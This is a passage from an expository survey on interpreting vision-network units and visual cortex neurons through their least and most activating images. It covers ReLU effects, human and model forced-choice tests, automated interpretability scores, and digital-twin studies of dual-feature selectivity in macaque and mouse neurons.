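Percentile exemplars need to be ranked by activation before the ReLU, because the ReLU sets every negative activation to zero and leaves those photographs tied. If unit 379's photographs were ranked after the ReLU, the ones at percentiles 10, 25, 50 and 75 would all be random picks from the tied group, which mixes opposing curves with plain walls and straight lines.

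La Rosa and colleagues and Oikarinen and Weng both leave out the negative values of ReLU layers, so for those layers the "full range" in both studies covers only the positive part.

La Rosa and colleagues also studied a layer without a ReLU in the network DenseNet161, which gives a rare view of the negative activations that a ReLU would set to zero. They call an activation range unspecialized if its best formula is generic, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", the kind of label their method also gives to untrained networks. The table shows how many of 128 units were unspecialized in each range.

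| Layer | Range 1 (lowest) | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a ReLU (ResNet18) | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Without a ReLU (DenseNet161) | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

After a ReLU, a unit's lowest activations get generic labels. Without a ReLU, the generic labels fall in the middle of the range, near zero, and the most negative activations match particular concepts as often as the most positive ones. Someone who looked only at the ReLU layer would conclude that low activations carry no specific content, but the ReLU may already have erased the negative values that do.

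As with the "and not" formulas, a match with a concept doesn't prove that the concept lowers the unit's activation. La Rosa and colleagues came closer to testing this when they hid everything in a photograph except the concepts in a range's label, then compared the unit's activations in that range with those on the full photograph. In 50 units of DenseNet161, the average similarity was 0.61 for the lowest range, 0.38 for the middle one and 0.56 for the highest.

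The labelled concepts alone reproduced the negative responses about as well as the positive ones. But the measure was cosine similarity, which is high whenever both sets of values are consistently negative, whatever their sizes. A unit that is negative on most inputs may therefore score well on a masked photograph for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Pasting patches into photographs would be a better test, but Hesse and colleagues used only the lowest-activating, highest-activating and random patches. Adding patches from the 1st, 10th and 25th percentiles would show whether suppression weakens steadily as activation rises or occurs only with the few lowest patches. If a patch from the 10th percentile had no more effect than a random one, the minimized image would show a rare event.

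## What viewers can predict from the highest and lowest images

If a unit's extreme images explain it well, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) with a forced-choice task, in which the viewer has to pick one of two options even when unsure.

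### The forced-choice test

Each trial concerns one unit of InceptionV1 and goes as follows:

1. The left side of the screen shows nine images that give the unit very low values, and the right side shows nine that give it very high values. These are the references.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The viewer picks the one that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
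4. The program shows the correct answer.

A viewer who guesses will be right half the time. The unit's value is the average over its channel before the ReLU, so the lowest images come from the negative end and aren't arbitrary picks from images tied at zero.

The references were ImageNet photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. Borowski and colleagues made the synthetic images by maximizing and minimizing the channel with the 2017 method. The two new images were always photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, plus or minus two standard errors.

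| Viewers | References shown | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine lowest and nine highest | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| 23 | Nine lowest and nine highest | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| 23 | One highest | 73 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 |

The ten viewers in the first experiment also did trials without references, and scored close to 50 percent on them. All ten knew convolutional networks. The second experiment included 10 people with that background and 13 without it, and the two groups did about equally well.

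Synthetic references help, but photographs help more. One reason may be that the new images were photographs from the same extremes as the photographic references, so they were likely to share colours, scenes and objects. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. The synthetic images also produced activations about ten times as large as the photographs did. Stopping the optimizer early, at the level that photographs reach, didn't help, because the images then had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Geirhos and colleagues later found that the network processes optimized images along a different route from photographs, which may also be part of the explanation.

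### What the lowest images add

Several viewers reported that the lowest images were crucial to their choices. If they could tell which of the two new photographs belonged with the low references, they could pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a viewer recognizes the high photograph with probability p and the low one with probability q, independently, and guesses if they recognize neither. Then

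accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)/2

| p (recognizes the high image) | q (recognizes the low image) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.84 | 92% |

A score of 92 percent is compatible with a viewer who understands only the positive end, only the negative end, or some of each.

The remarks about the lowest images led the researchers to vary the references in the second experiment. They report that accuracy tended to improve when they added low images and when they showed nine images instead of one, and that the gains were larger for photographs than for synthetic images. The rise from 73 to 91 percent in the table combines both changes, so the low images account for only part of it.

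A viewer can also answer correctly without identifying the feature at either end. If the high references are green outdoor scenes and the low ones are indoor portraits, matching the backgrounds may be enough. Viewers said they used colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and the feedback after each trial helped some of them learn new strategies. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when viewers chose correctly, and didn't know how the viewers had done it.

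For one unit in mixed4a, both the low and high synthetic reference images contained eyes. The low images also had limb-like shapes, and the high ones had earthy colours. The high photograph showed a frog, which could match either set. Eight of ten viewers still chose correctly with synthetic references, and nine did with photographs. These results don't show whether the unit responds to eyes, earthy colours or both.

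The test doesn't reveal much about how the two ends are related either. One mixed3a unit seemed to contrast horizontal stripes with vertical ones, which are real opposites, but some of the easiest units contrasted dogs with humans, or food with cats. Viewers can sort new photographs into either kind of pair because they can see reference images from both ends. Hamblin and colleagues' viewers had the harder task of finding the lowest image after seeing only high ones.

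A correct choice also doesn't show why the low photograph produces a low activation. The photograph may contain something that suppresses the unit, but the viewer may have recognized the photograph by something else that often appears in the same pictures.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with photographs that strongly activate units of InceptionV1. They covered part of each photograph with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square, trying every position, and kept the versions with the highest and lowest activation. Viewers had to choose which of the two activated the unit more.

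The references were nine high-activation images, with no low-activation ones. Different groups of 50 crowd workers saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture, photographs blurred except at the most important patch, or no references.

| References | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

Viewers without references did better than chance, probably because some positions are obviously more important than others. A rule that always leaves the main object uncovered scored 63 percent, and so did a rule that covers the part with the least contrast. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

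*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as the accuracy people reach with it minus the accuracy they reach without it. Photographs raised accuracy by about 40 points in the 2020 test and by 6 or 7 in the covering test. Extreme images seem to help viewers recognize similar images much more than they help them locate the part that matters.

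But the two tasks differ in other ways. A square of fixed size often covers several things, and viewers did better when the two versions produced very different activations. Low references might also have helped a little, because covering a patch can raise a unit's activation if the patch contains an inhibitor. But the photographs were among the most activating available, so they probably contained few strong inhibitors.

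The matching test for the negative end would use Hesse and colleagues' pasted patches. Viewers would see a unit's lowest images, then two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a different patch pasted in. They would choose the copy whose patch lowered the unit's activation more. Some viewers should not see these reference images, to measure how well people choose using only general knowledge about pictures.

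### New images from nearer the middle

The 2020 test used the easiest possible photographs, with the high ones drawn from the top 110 of 50,000, or about 0.2 percent. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on a larger scale and then made it harder. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. They again used nine low and nine high images as references.

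The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two Vision Transformers and two CLIP models. With photographs as references, viewers chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer, than on InceptionV1, the oldest. Photographs helped viewers more than synthetic images did for every network where the researchers compared the two.

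Some of the units were outputs of blocks with skip connections, which in a standard ResNet have already passed through a ReLU. The "lowest" reference images for those units may have been picked arbitrarily from many photographs with zero activation, which would make them less informative than the lowest images in the 2020 experiment.

The harder versions of the test used ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. The researchers kept the references at the extremes but took the new images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, presumably with matching positions at the low end. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th. The researchers didn't test synthetic references at lower percentiles because viewers had scored fairly low with them even in the easy test.

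Even images at the 99th percentile are far from typical. Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50, about 90 percent of a channel's impact came from images below the 98th percentile. Viewers' predictions are therefore most accurate on images that account for little of a channel's impact.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit's highest activations formed a separate cluster, the references and the new images might show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody could predict one from the other. They found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, and concluded that both sets came from the same regime. But a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture. The ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones would cause this problem without a gap in its distribution.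 The drop in accuracy could mean that the references describe the feature poorly, or that the unit responds to something else at lower activations.

The units that viewers understood best in the easy test didn't reliably stay understandable in the harder ones, so the easy score can't identify units whose extreme images are good guides to the rest of their range.

### Scores that need no viewers

All three studies tested networks that are now several years old, and testing with people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that measuring all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human testing.

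A program can take the forced-choice test if it can measure how similar two images are. For example, it could take each new image's average similarity to the high references, subtract its average similarity to the low ones, and pick the image with the larger difference. Suppose one photograph has an average similarity of 0.5 to the high references and 0.4 to the low ones, and the other has 0.5 and 0.2. The high references alone can't separate them, but with the low ones the program picks the second photograph, because its difference is 0.3 and the first's is 0.1. The program can do this without identifying the feature, so the test doesn't require knowing what the feature is.

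Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, present what they describe as the first measure of a vision unit's interpretability that can be computed on a large scale. It correlates well with the human scores. A workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that the researchers checked the measure's predictions in a new experiment with people. Its project page reports that the score reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks. The score therefore predicts how people do on this kind of test, but it shares the test's weaknesses, so a high score could still come from matching backgrounds or from recognizing only the low images.

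Other measures rate a set of example images directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes measures that include a "clarity" score for how easy it is to see what the examples have in common and a "polysemanticity" score for whether they show several distinct things. The project also compared its measures with people's judgments in user studies. A researcher could apply both scores to a unit's nine lowest images, separately from the nine highest, to learn whether the negative end has a common theme. The forced-choice test can't show this because it combines the two ends in a single answer.

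### How much the bottom images help a language model

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured the contribution of low images separately, using newer networks and a model in place of the viewer. They trained sparse autoencoders on two Vision Transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using two collections of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet. For each combination of network and collection, they chose 1,000 features and five pairs of new photographs per feature. The network represented the two photographs in a pair as very similar overall, but one activated the feature strongly and the other barely or not at all.

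GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, then had to pick the photograph with the higher activation. It saw different kinds of evidence in different conditions:

- **Top images** activate the feature most, and come with a heat map of where they do so.
- **Bottom images** have the lowest activations.
- **Reconstructions** are versions of the top images with the feature turned down and up.

| Photographs and network | Top | Top and reconstructions | Top and bottom | All three |
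|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

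Adding bottom images to the top ones raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 points, with gains of 4 to 7 points on birds and cars and about 2 on ImageNet. Adding reconstructions raised it by an average of 0.8 points over top images alone, and by 1.0 over top and bottom images together. The paper is mainly about reconstructions, but the bottom images helped about five times as much and take almost no effort to collect.

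The difference between the collections is probably due to how much the bottom images have in common with the top ones. In a collection of birds, both show birds, so the model can rule out "bird" as what the unit responds to and compare smaller differences such as tail colour. In ImageNet, a bottom image may show a teapot, which differs from the top images in almost every respect and so rules out very few explanations.

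The measured gain from bottom images may even be an underestimate. The printed instructions for the top-and-bottom condition don't mention a heat map, unlike those for the other conditions with top images. If the model didn't get one, it had less information about the top images than in the condition it's compared with. The heat map seems to matter, since in a smaller test on 200 features, marking the active regions with a heat map gave 70.6 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for outlining them.

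The smaller tests also show how much the results depend on which features are chosen. With top images alone, accuracy was 63.4 percent on another set of 200 features from the same birds and network, compared with 70.6 percent on the earlier set under apparently the same conditions. Adding bottom images raised the 63.4 to 69.4, and adding reconstructions as well raised it to 72.9. When GPT-5.6-Terra had to summarize the evidence in one sentence and choose based on that sentence, bottom images raised accuracy from 62.9 to 67.3 percent, and reconstructions added nothing more. Two common automatic measures, which compare such sentences with the active image regions, hardly changed between conditions, so they would not have shown the benefit of bottom images.

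"Bottom" has a weaker meaning here than in the tests on InceptionV1. A feature in this kind of autoencoder is either active or at zero, and the researchers excluded features that are often active. A bottom image is therefore one of many in which the feature is absent, and it need not contain anything that suppresses the feature. Adding such images still gave a 5-point improvement. Some of the benefit that Borowski and colleagues' viewers got from minimally activating images may also have come from contrast with any image that lacks the feature. To test this, a researcher could show some viewers a unit's nine lowest images and others nine photographs with activations near zero. The difference between the groups would measure what the negative end itself contributes.

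The reconstructions avoid some of the ambiguity of photographs because they change one feature and keep the rest of the picture. For one feature, the top and bottom photographs suggested pale tail feathers but also fitted the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up in a reconstruction made the tail whiter. To make a reconstruction, Gu and colleagues multiply the feature's coefficient by a chosen factor in the patches where it is most active, and a decoder turns the altered representation back into an image. A factor of 0 removes the feature, so the resulting picture shows its absence, as a bottom image does. When they ran the reconstructions through the network again, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64 percent of cases.

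## Least exciting images for neurons in visual cortex

Neurons in an animal's brain also respond to some images by firing less. Neuroscientists can't find the image that lowers a neuron's firing most by running the same optimization as for an artificial unit, because nobody can compute how a living neuron's response depends on each pixel. An animal can also look at only some thousands of images in a session. Neuroscientists therefore train a deep network, called a digital twin, to predict the neuron's responses, and optimize images on the network instead.

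### A network fitted to each neuron

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, made digital twins of neurons in two areas of the macaque brain. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. Thin probes recorded the neurons' electrical pulses, called spikes, while the monkeys kept their eyes on a dot and images appeared for 120 milliseconds each. The recordings cover 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two monkeys per area.

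A twin has a core that many neurons share and a separate readout for each neuron. The core is part of a network already trained to classify images. For V1, the researchers took an early layer of a ConvNeXt and adjusted its weights to fit the recordings. For V4, they took a middle layer of a ResNet50 and left its weights unchanged. The readout learns which place in the layer's grid matches the part of the view that the neuron responds to, and computes a weighted sum z of the features there. A smooth function then turns z into a predicted firing rate.

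A V4 twin is a direction in a ResNet50 layer, chosen so that its activation follows one neuron's firing. The predicted rate is a smooth function that always rises with z, so the image with the lowest z also has the lowest predicted rate.

The researchers tested the twins on images left out of training, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, which the monkeys saw repeatedly. They kept a neuron if its twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average recorded responses. In V1, 443 neurons passed (98 percent), but in V4 only 205 did (52 percent).

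### Firing at rest

Many cortical neurons fire even while the animal looks at a blank grey screen. A rough model of such a neuron's firing rate is max(b + d, 0), where b is its resting rate and d is the effect of the image. This is the formula for a ReLU unit with bias b. The table uses invented numbers to compare a neuron that rests at 20 spikes per second with a unit whose bias is −1.

| Effect of the image, d | Neuron with b = 20 | Unit with b = −1 |
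|---|---|---|
| +40 | 60 | 39 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| −15 | 5 | 0 |
| −30 | 0 | 0 |

An image that lowers the neuron's firing rate from 20 to 5 reduces the input to every neuron that receives its spikes. The ReLU unit outputs 0 with or without the same inhibition. The objection that ReLU hides how far a unit's pre-activation has fallen therefore applies to the neuron only once its firing rate reaches zero.

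Researchers measure how much a neuron uses the range below its resting rate by the skewness of its responses, meaning how lopsided their distribution is. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, 2 for an exponential one, and higher still for a neuron that is silent for most images and fires strongly for a few. Karantzas and colleagues found that neurons with higher resting rates tended to have less skewed responses.

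*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) compared the median skewness of macaque neurons with that of ResNet50 units after ReLU. The inferotemporal cortex (IT) comes after V4.

| Stage | Macaque cortex | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.17 (V1) | 0.99 |
| Middle | 0.87 (V4) | 2.06 |
| Late | 0.69 (IT) | 4.43 |

Network units and cortical neurons are similar in the early stages, but deeper network units become more one-sided while cortical neurons don't. Random variation in spike counts probably makes the neurons look somewhat more symmetrical than they are, but it's unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one in the last row.

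### Synthesized and screened images

Karantzas and colleagues used two methods to find the images that most and least excite each neuron. They synthesized most and least exciting inputs by starting from noise and taking 256 optimization steps to raise or lower the predicted firing rate. For V1 they changed the pixels. For V4 they changed only the image's Fourier phases, as in MACO, and fixed the amplitudes at the average for photographs. They found the most and least activating images by running about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 200,000 computer-rendered scenes through the twins and ranking them by predicted rate.

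All images had the same total contrast, so a low response couldn't come from a faint image. The screened images were also masked to show only the region the neurons respond to.

The least exciting images had clear content. In V1, they showed edges and gratings that differed from the neuron's preferred ones in orientation, stripe width, position or texture. In V4, they showed different contours, colour combinations and textures from those that excited the neuron.

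Simulations of two neurons suggest that a neuron's least exciting images don't always have something in common. The first neuron was a single linear filter, a standard model of V1's "simple" cells. Its least exciting images had the same orientation as its most exciting ones, but with the stripes shifted, much as InceptionV1's first layer reverses light and dark. The second combined several shifted filters, a standard model of "complex" cells, and its least exciting images had nothing in common. Most of the real V1 neurons fitted neither pattern.

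### How many neurons have two features

A neuron has what the researchers call dual-feature selectivity when one feature excites it and a different one suppresses it. They looked for this selectivity only in neurons with a skewness below 2, which they call non-sparse. These were 168 of the 205 V4 neurons (82 percent) and apparently 315 of the 443 V1 neurons (71 percent).

These shares probably overstate how common two-sided neurons are. A response distribution with a skewness of 1.9 is almost as lopsided as an exponential distribution, which has no lower tail. The researchers say that skewness varies continuously, that they chose the cut-off for convenience, and that their main findings don't depend on its exact value. The V4 share also leaves out the 189 neurons whose twins predicted their responses too poorly.

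A better test is whether a neuron's least activating images look alike. The researchers compared each neuron's ten least activating images with one another and with random images, using DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of how similar two pictures look. The ten images were significantly alike for all 168 V4 neurons. In V1, the ten least activating images were significantly alike for 281 of the 315 neurons, and the ten most activating images for 293. On average, the least activating images were about as alike as the most activating ones.

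They repeated the work in eight mice, with 598 neurons in V1, 350 in the lateromedial area (LM) and 126 in the laterointermediate area (LI). LM and LI help mice recognize objects. Twins for 999 of the 1,074 neurons passed the same test. The mouse neurons also ranged from one-sided to two-sided, and the least exciting images of the two-sided ones shared recognizable content. For the mice, they only screened existing images and didn't synthesize new ones.

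### What the two features have to do with each other

Karantzas and colleagues saw no clear or consistent relationship between the feature that excites a neuron and the one that suppresses it. They compared the features only by eye, and say the relationship still needs to be measured.

Gondur and colleagues tested whether a neuron's preferred image determines its "anti-preferred" image, using models of 219 V4 neurons. They described both images for each neuron with 34 properties, such as contrast, colour and curvature. For each neuron, they then listed the neurons with the most similar preferred images and those with the most similar anti-preferred images. If one image determined the other, the two lists would largely match, as they did for simulated V1 neurons whose least exciting orientation was always at right angles to their most exciting one. For the V4 models, the lists overlapped little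 more than they did after the researchers shuffled the pairings. Neurons with similar preferred images therefore usually have different anti-preferred images, at least in a sample of this size.

The suppressing features don't suppress neurons in general, however. In Karantzas and colleagues' twins, images that suppressed one neuron tended to affect others strongly too, exciting some and suppressing others. The same held for neurons in a different monkey. Hesse and colleagues' pasted-patch experiment lacked this kind of control, which tests whether a pattern simply lowers responses in all neurons.

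The two features also partly account for a neuron's predicted responses to ordinary images. For each V4 neuron, the researchers measured how similar about 200,000 rendered scenes were to the neuron's least and most activating images. A linear fit on these two similarities explained an average of 23 percent of the variation in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13 percent for sparse ones, compared with 4 and 2 percent when random images replaced the extremes. For non-sparse neurons, both similarities contributed to the fit, but about three quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

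### Checking the predictions in animals

Karantzas and colleagues tested their predictions on held-out test images and didn't show the monkeys any least exciting inputs. For each neuron, they checked where the image with the lowest predicted response ranked among the recorded responses. For non-sparse neurons, it ranked near the bottom, with a response below the resting rate. For sparse neurons, it could rank almost anywhere, because most images left those neurons near their resting rate.

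This supports the twins' predictions for 75 or 150 images, whose responses are far from the extremes found among a million. For those extremes, separate networks trained on the same recordings also predicted very high or very low responses to the synthesized and screened images. This agreement makes it less likely that one network's quirks produced the images, but the networks could share errors that come from the recordings.

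Gondur and colleagues trained models on V4 recordings and used them to pick the ten images with the highest predicted responses (preferred) and the ten with the lowest (anti-preferred) from 500,000 photographs. They showed these to a monkey in a later session along with hundreds of random photographs. For the typical neuron, the median response to the preferred images was above 98.5 percent of the responses to random photographs, while the median response to the anti-preferred images was above only 5.5 percent. The anti-preferred images also lowered firing below its level during the blank screen that followed, so they suppressed the neuron rather than just failing to excite it.

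In experiments on visual cortex, synthesized and natural preferred images drove real neurons about equally well, but natural anti-preferred images suppressed them more strongly than synthesized ones did. One likely reason is that errors in the model can let an optimizer find images that lower the predicted response but not the neuron's firing.

### What the reviewers doubted

The journal eLife published *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* along with the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. Both reviewers praised the work, but one wrote that "it remains unclear what exactly these axes are and how they arise". The same reviewer noted that neuroscientists already knew suppression could be selective, and doubted that the term "dual feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance.

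The researchers replied that the suppressing images in V1 differ from the preferred ones in several properties at once, which no single known mechanism predicts. They consider it a new finding that neurons in an area draw both their exciting and suppressing features from a common set. This doesn't explain where the features come from. The paper says that the recordings can't show whether the suppression comes from direct inhibitory input, and that finding out will require maps of the connections between neurons.

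The reviewer also worried that the twins predicted the responses of half the V4 neurons poorly. The researchers blamed V4's greater complexity and the twins' lack of information about an image's surroundings and the images shown before it. They argued that keeping only well-predicted neurons protects the findings. That is true for those neurons, but the other half may behave differently.

They conceded that contrast may still have some effect, particularly on suppression, because equal total contrast doesn't guarantee equal effective contrast for neurons that respond nonlinearly. They made all these changes in the text, without new analyses.

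### Describing both ends in words

In May 2026, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used the twins to put each neuron's preferences into words. For every neuron, they did the following:

1. They took the 15 most activating photographs and, for non-sparse neurons, also the 15 least activating.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model from Google, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph.
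3. From the captions, the model wrote a short description of what excites the neuron and what suppresses it, in visual terms. For example, it should prefer "a glossy, dark spherical form" to "an eye".
4. It turned the description into prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, made new pictures from them.
5. The researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response.

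They then checked how each neuron's predicted response to its best picture ranked among its predicted responses to natural photographs. As a control, they ran the same search on random photographs. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best picture passed each threshold.

| Area and end | Threshold | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
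| V4, suppressing | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V4, suppressing | Below the 1st percentile | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, exciting | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, suppressing | Below the 10th percentile | 59.5 | 43.8 |
| V1, suppressing | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| V1, suppressing | Below the 1st percentile | 47.8 | 4.0 |

In V4, descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked as well as descriptions of what excites it. In V1, the suppressing descriptions failed for about four in ten neurons, but most neurons that reached the lowest tenth also reached the lowest hundredth. These descriptions therefore seem to work very well for about half of V1 neurons and hardly at all for many of the rest.

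Lad and colleagues suggest that a V1 neuron may have many different suppressors, so a single description can't cover them all. They also suggest that words and image generators handle exact orientations and stripe widths poorly. But as they point out, this imprecision should have hurt the results for exciting images more than for suppressing ones, because an image has to match a neuron's preferred pattern closely to excite it. The first explanation therefore fits the results better.

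No animal saw these pictures, and the same twin was used to pick the original photographs and score the new ones, so an error in the twin would affect both. The training data for the V4 twin's core included ImageNet photographs, and the data for the captioning and image models probably did too, which may help the models agree with one another. The random photographs did far worse on the same twin, so the descriptions do contain something specific to each neuron, but Lad and colleagues accept that the result may not extend to other kinds of images.

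### What carries over to artificial units

The V4 twins are directions in a ResNet50 layer, so Karantzas and colleagues have in effect shown that a direction in an artificial network can have recognizable content at both ends without the two being opposites. This agrees with findings from the late layers of InceptionV1. But they chose these directions to match neurons, so we can't tell from this result how common such directions are among those the network itself uses.

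In an artificial network, suppression benefits later neurons only if the suppressed unit's output is usually well above zero. This is true of some ReLU units, such as InceptionV1's black-and-white detectors, but not of curve detector 379. Researchers can check a unit by counting how often its output is above zero on ordinary photographs.

Gondur and colleagues measured how much the lower tail helps with recognizing objects. They trained a small network to name the object in a picture from the responses of their V4 models, with or without the part of each response below a threshold. Without that part, the network needed about 2.5 times as many model neurons to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet50 units read before the ReLU, the ratio was 1.6, so their negative values also contained useful information, but less.

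The images that activate a unit least can help predict its responses, even if the unit never outputs a negative value. Networks trained to imitate ResNet50 units from 2,000 images each did better with a mixture of the most and least activating images than with the most activating images alone, whether the units' outputs were taken before or after the ReLU. For example, a network trained only on images of dogs can't learn that a dog detector ignores cats and aeroplanes.

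Seeing the least exciting images helped people less consistently. In a forced-choice test modelled on that of Borowski and colleagues, viewers predicted the responses of V4 model neurons best when they had seen both preferred and anti-preferred images. For ResNet50 units, they did about as well with the preferred images alone. Borowski and colleagues had found that the least activating images were crucial for viewers, but they ranked images by activation before the ReLU. If the images for the ResNet50 units were ranked after the ReLU, the least activating ones would have been arbitrary picks from those tied at zero, which could explain the difference.
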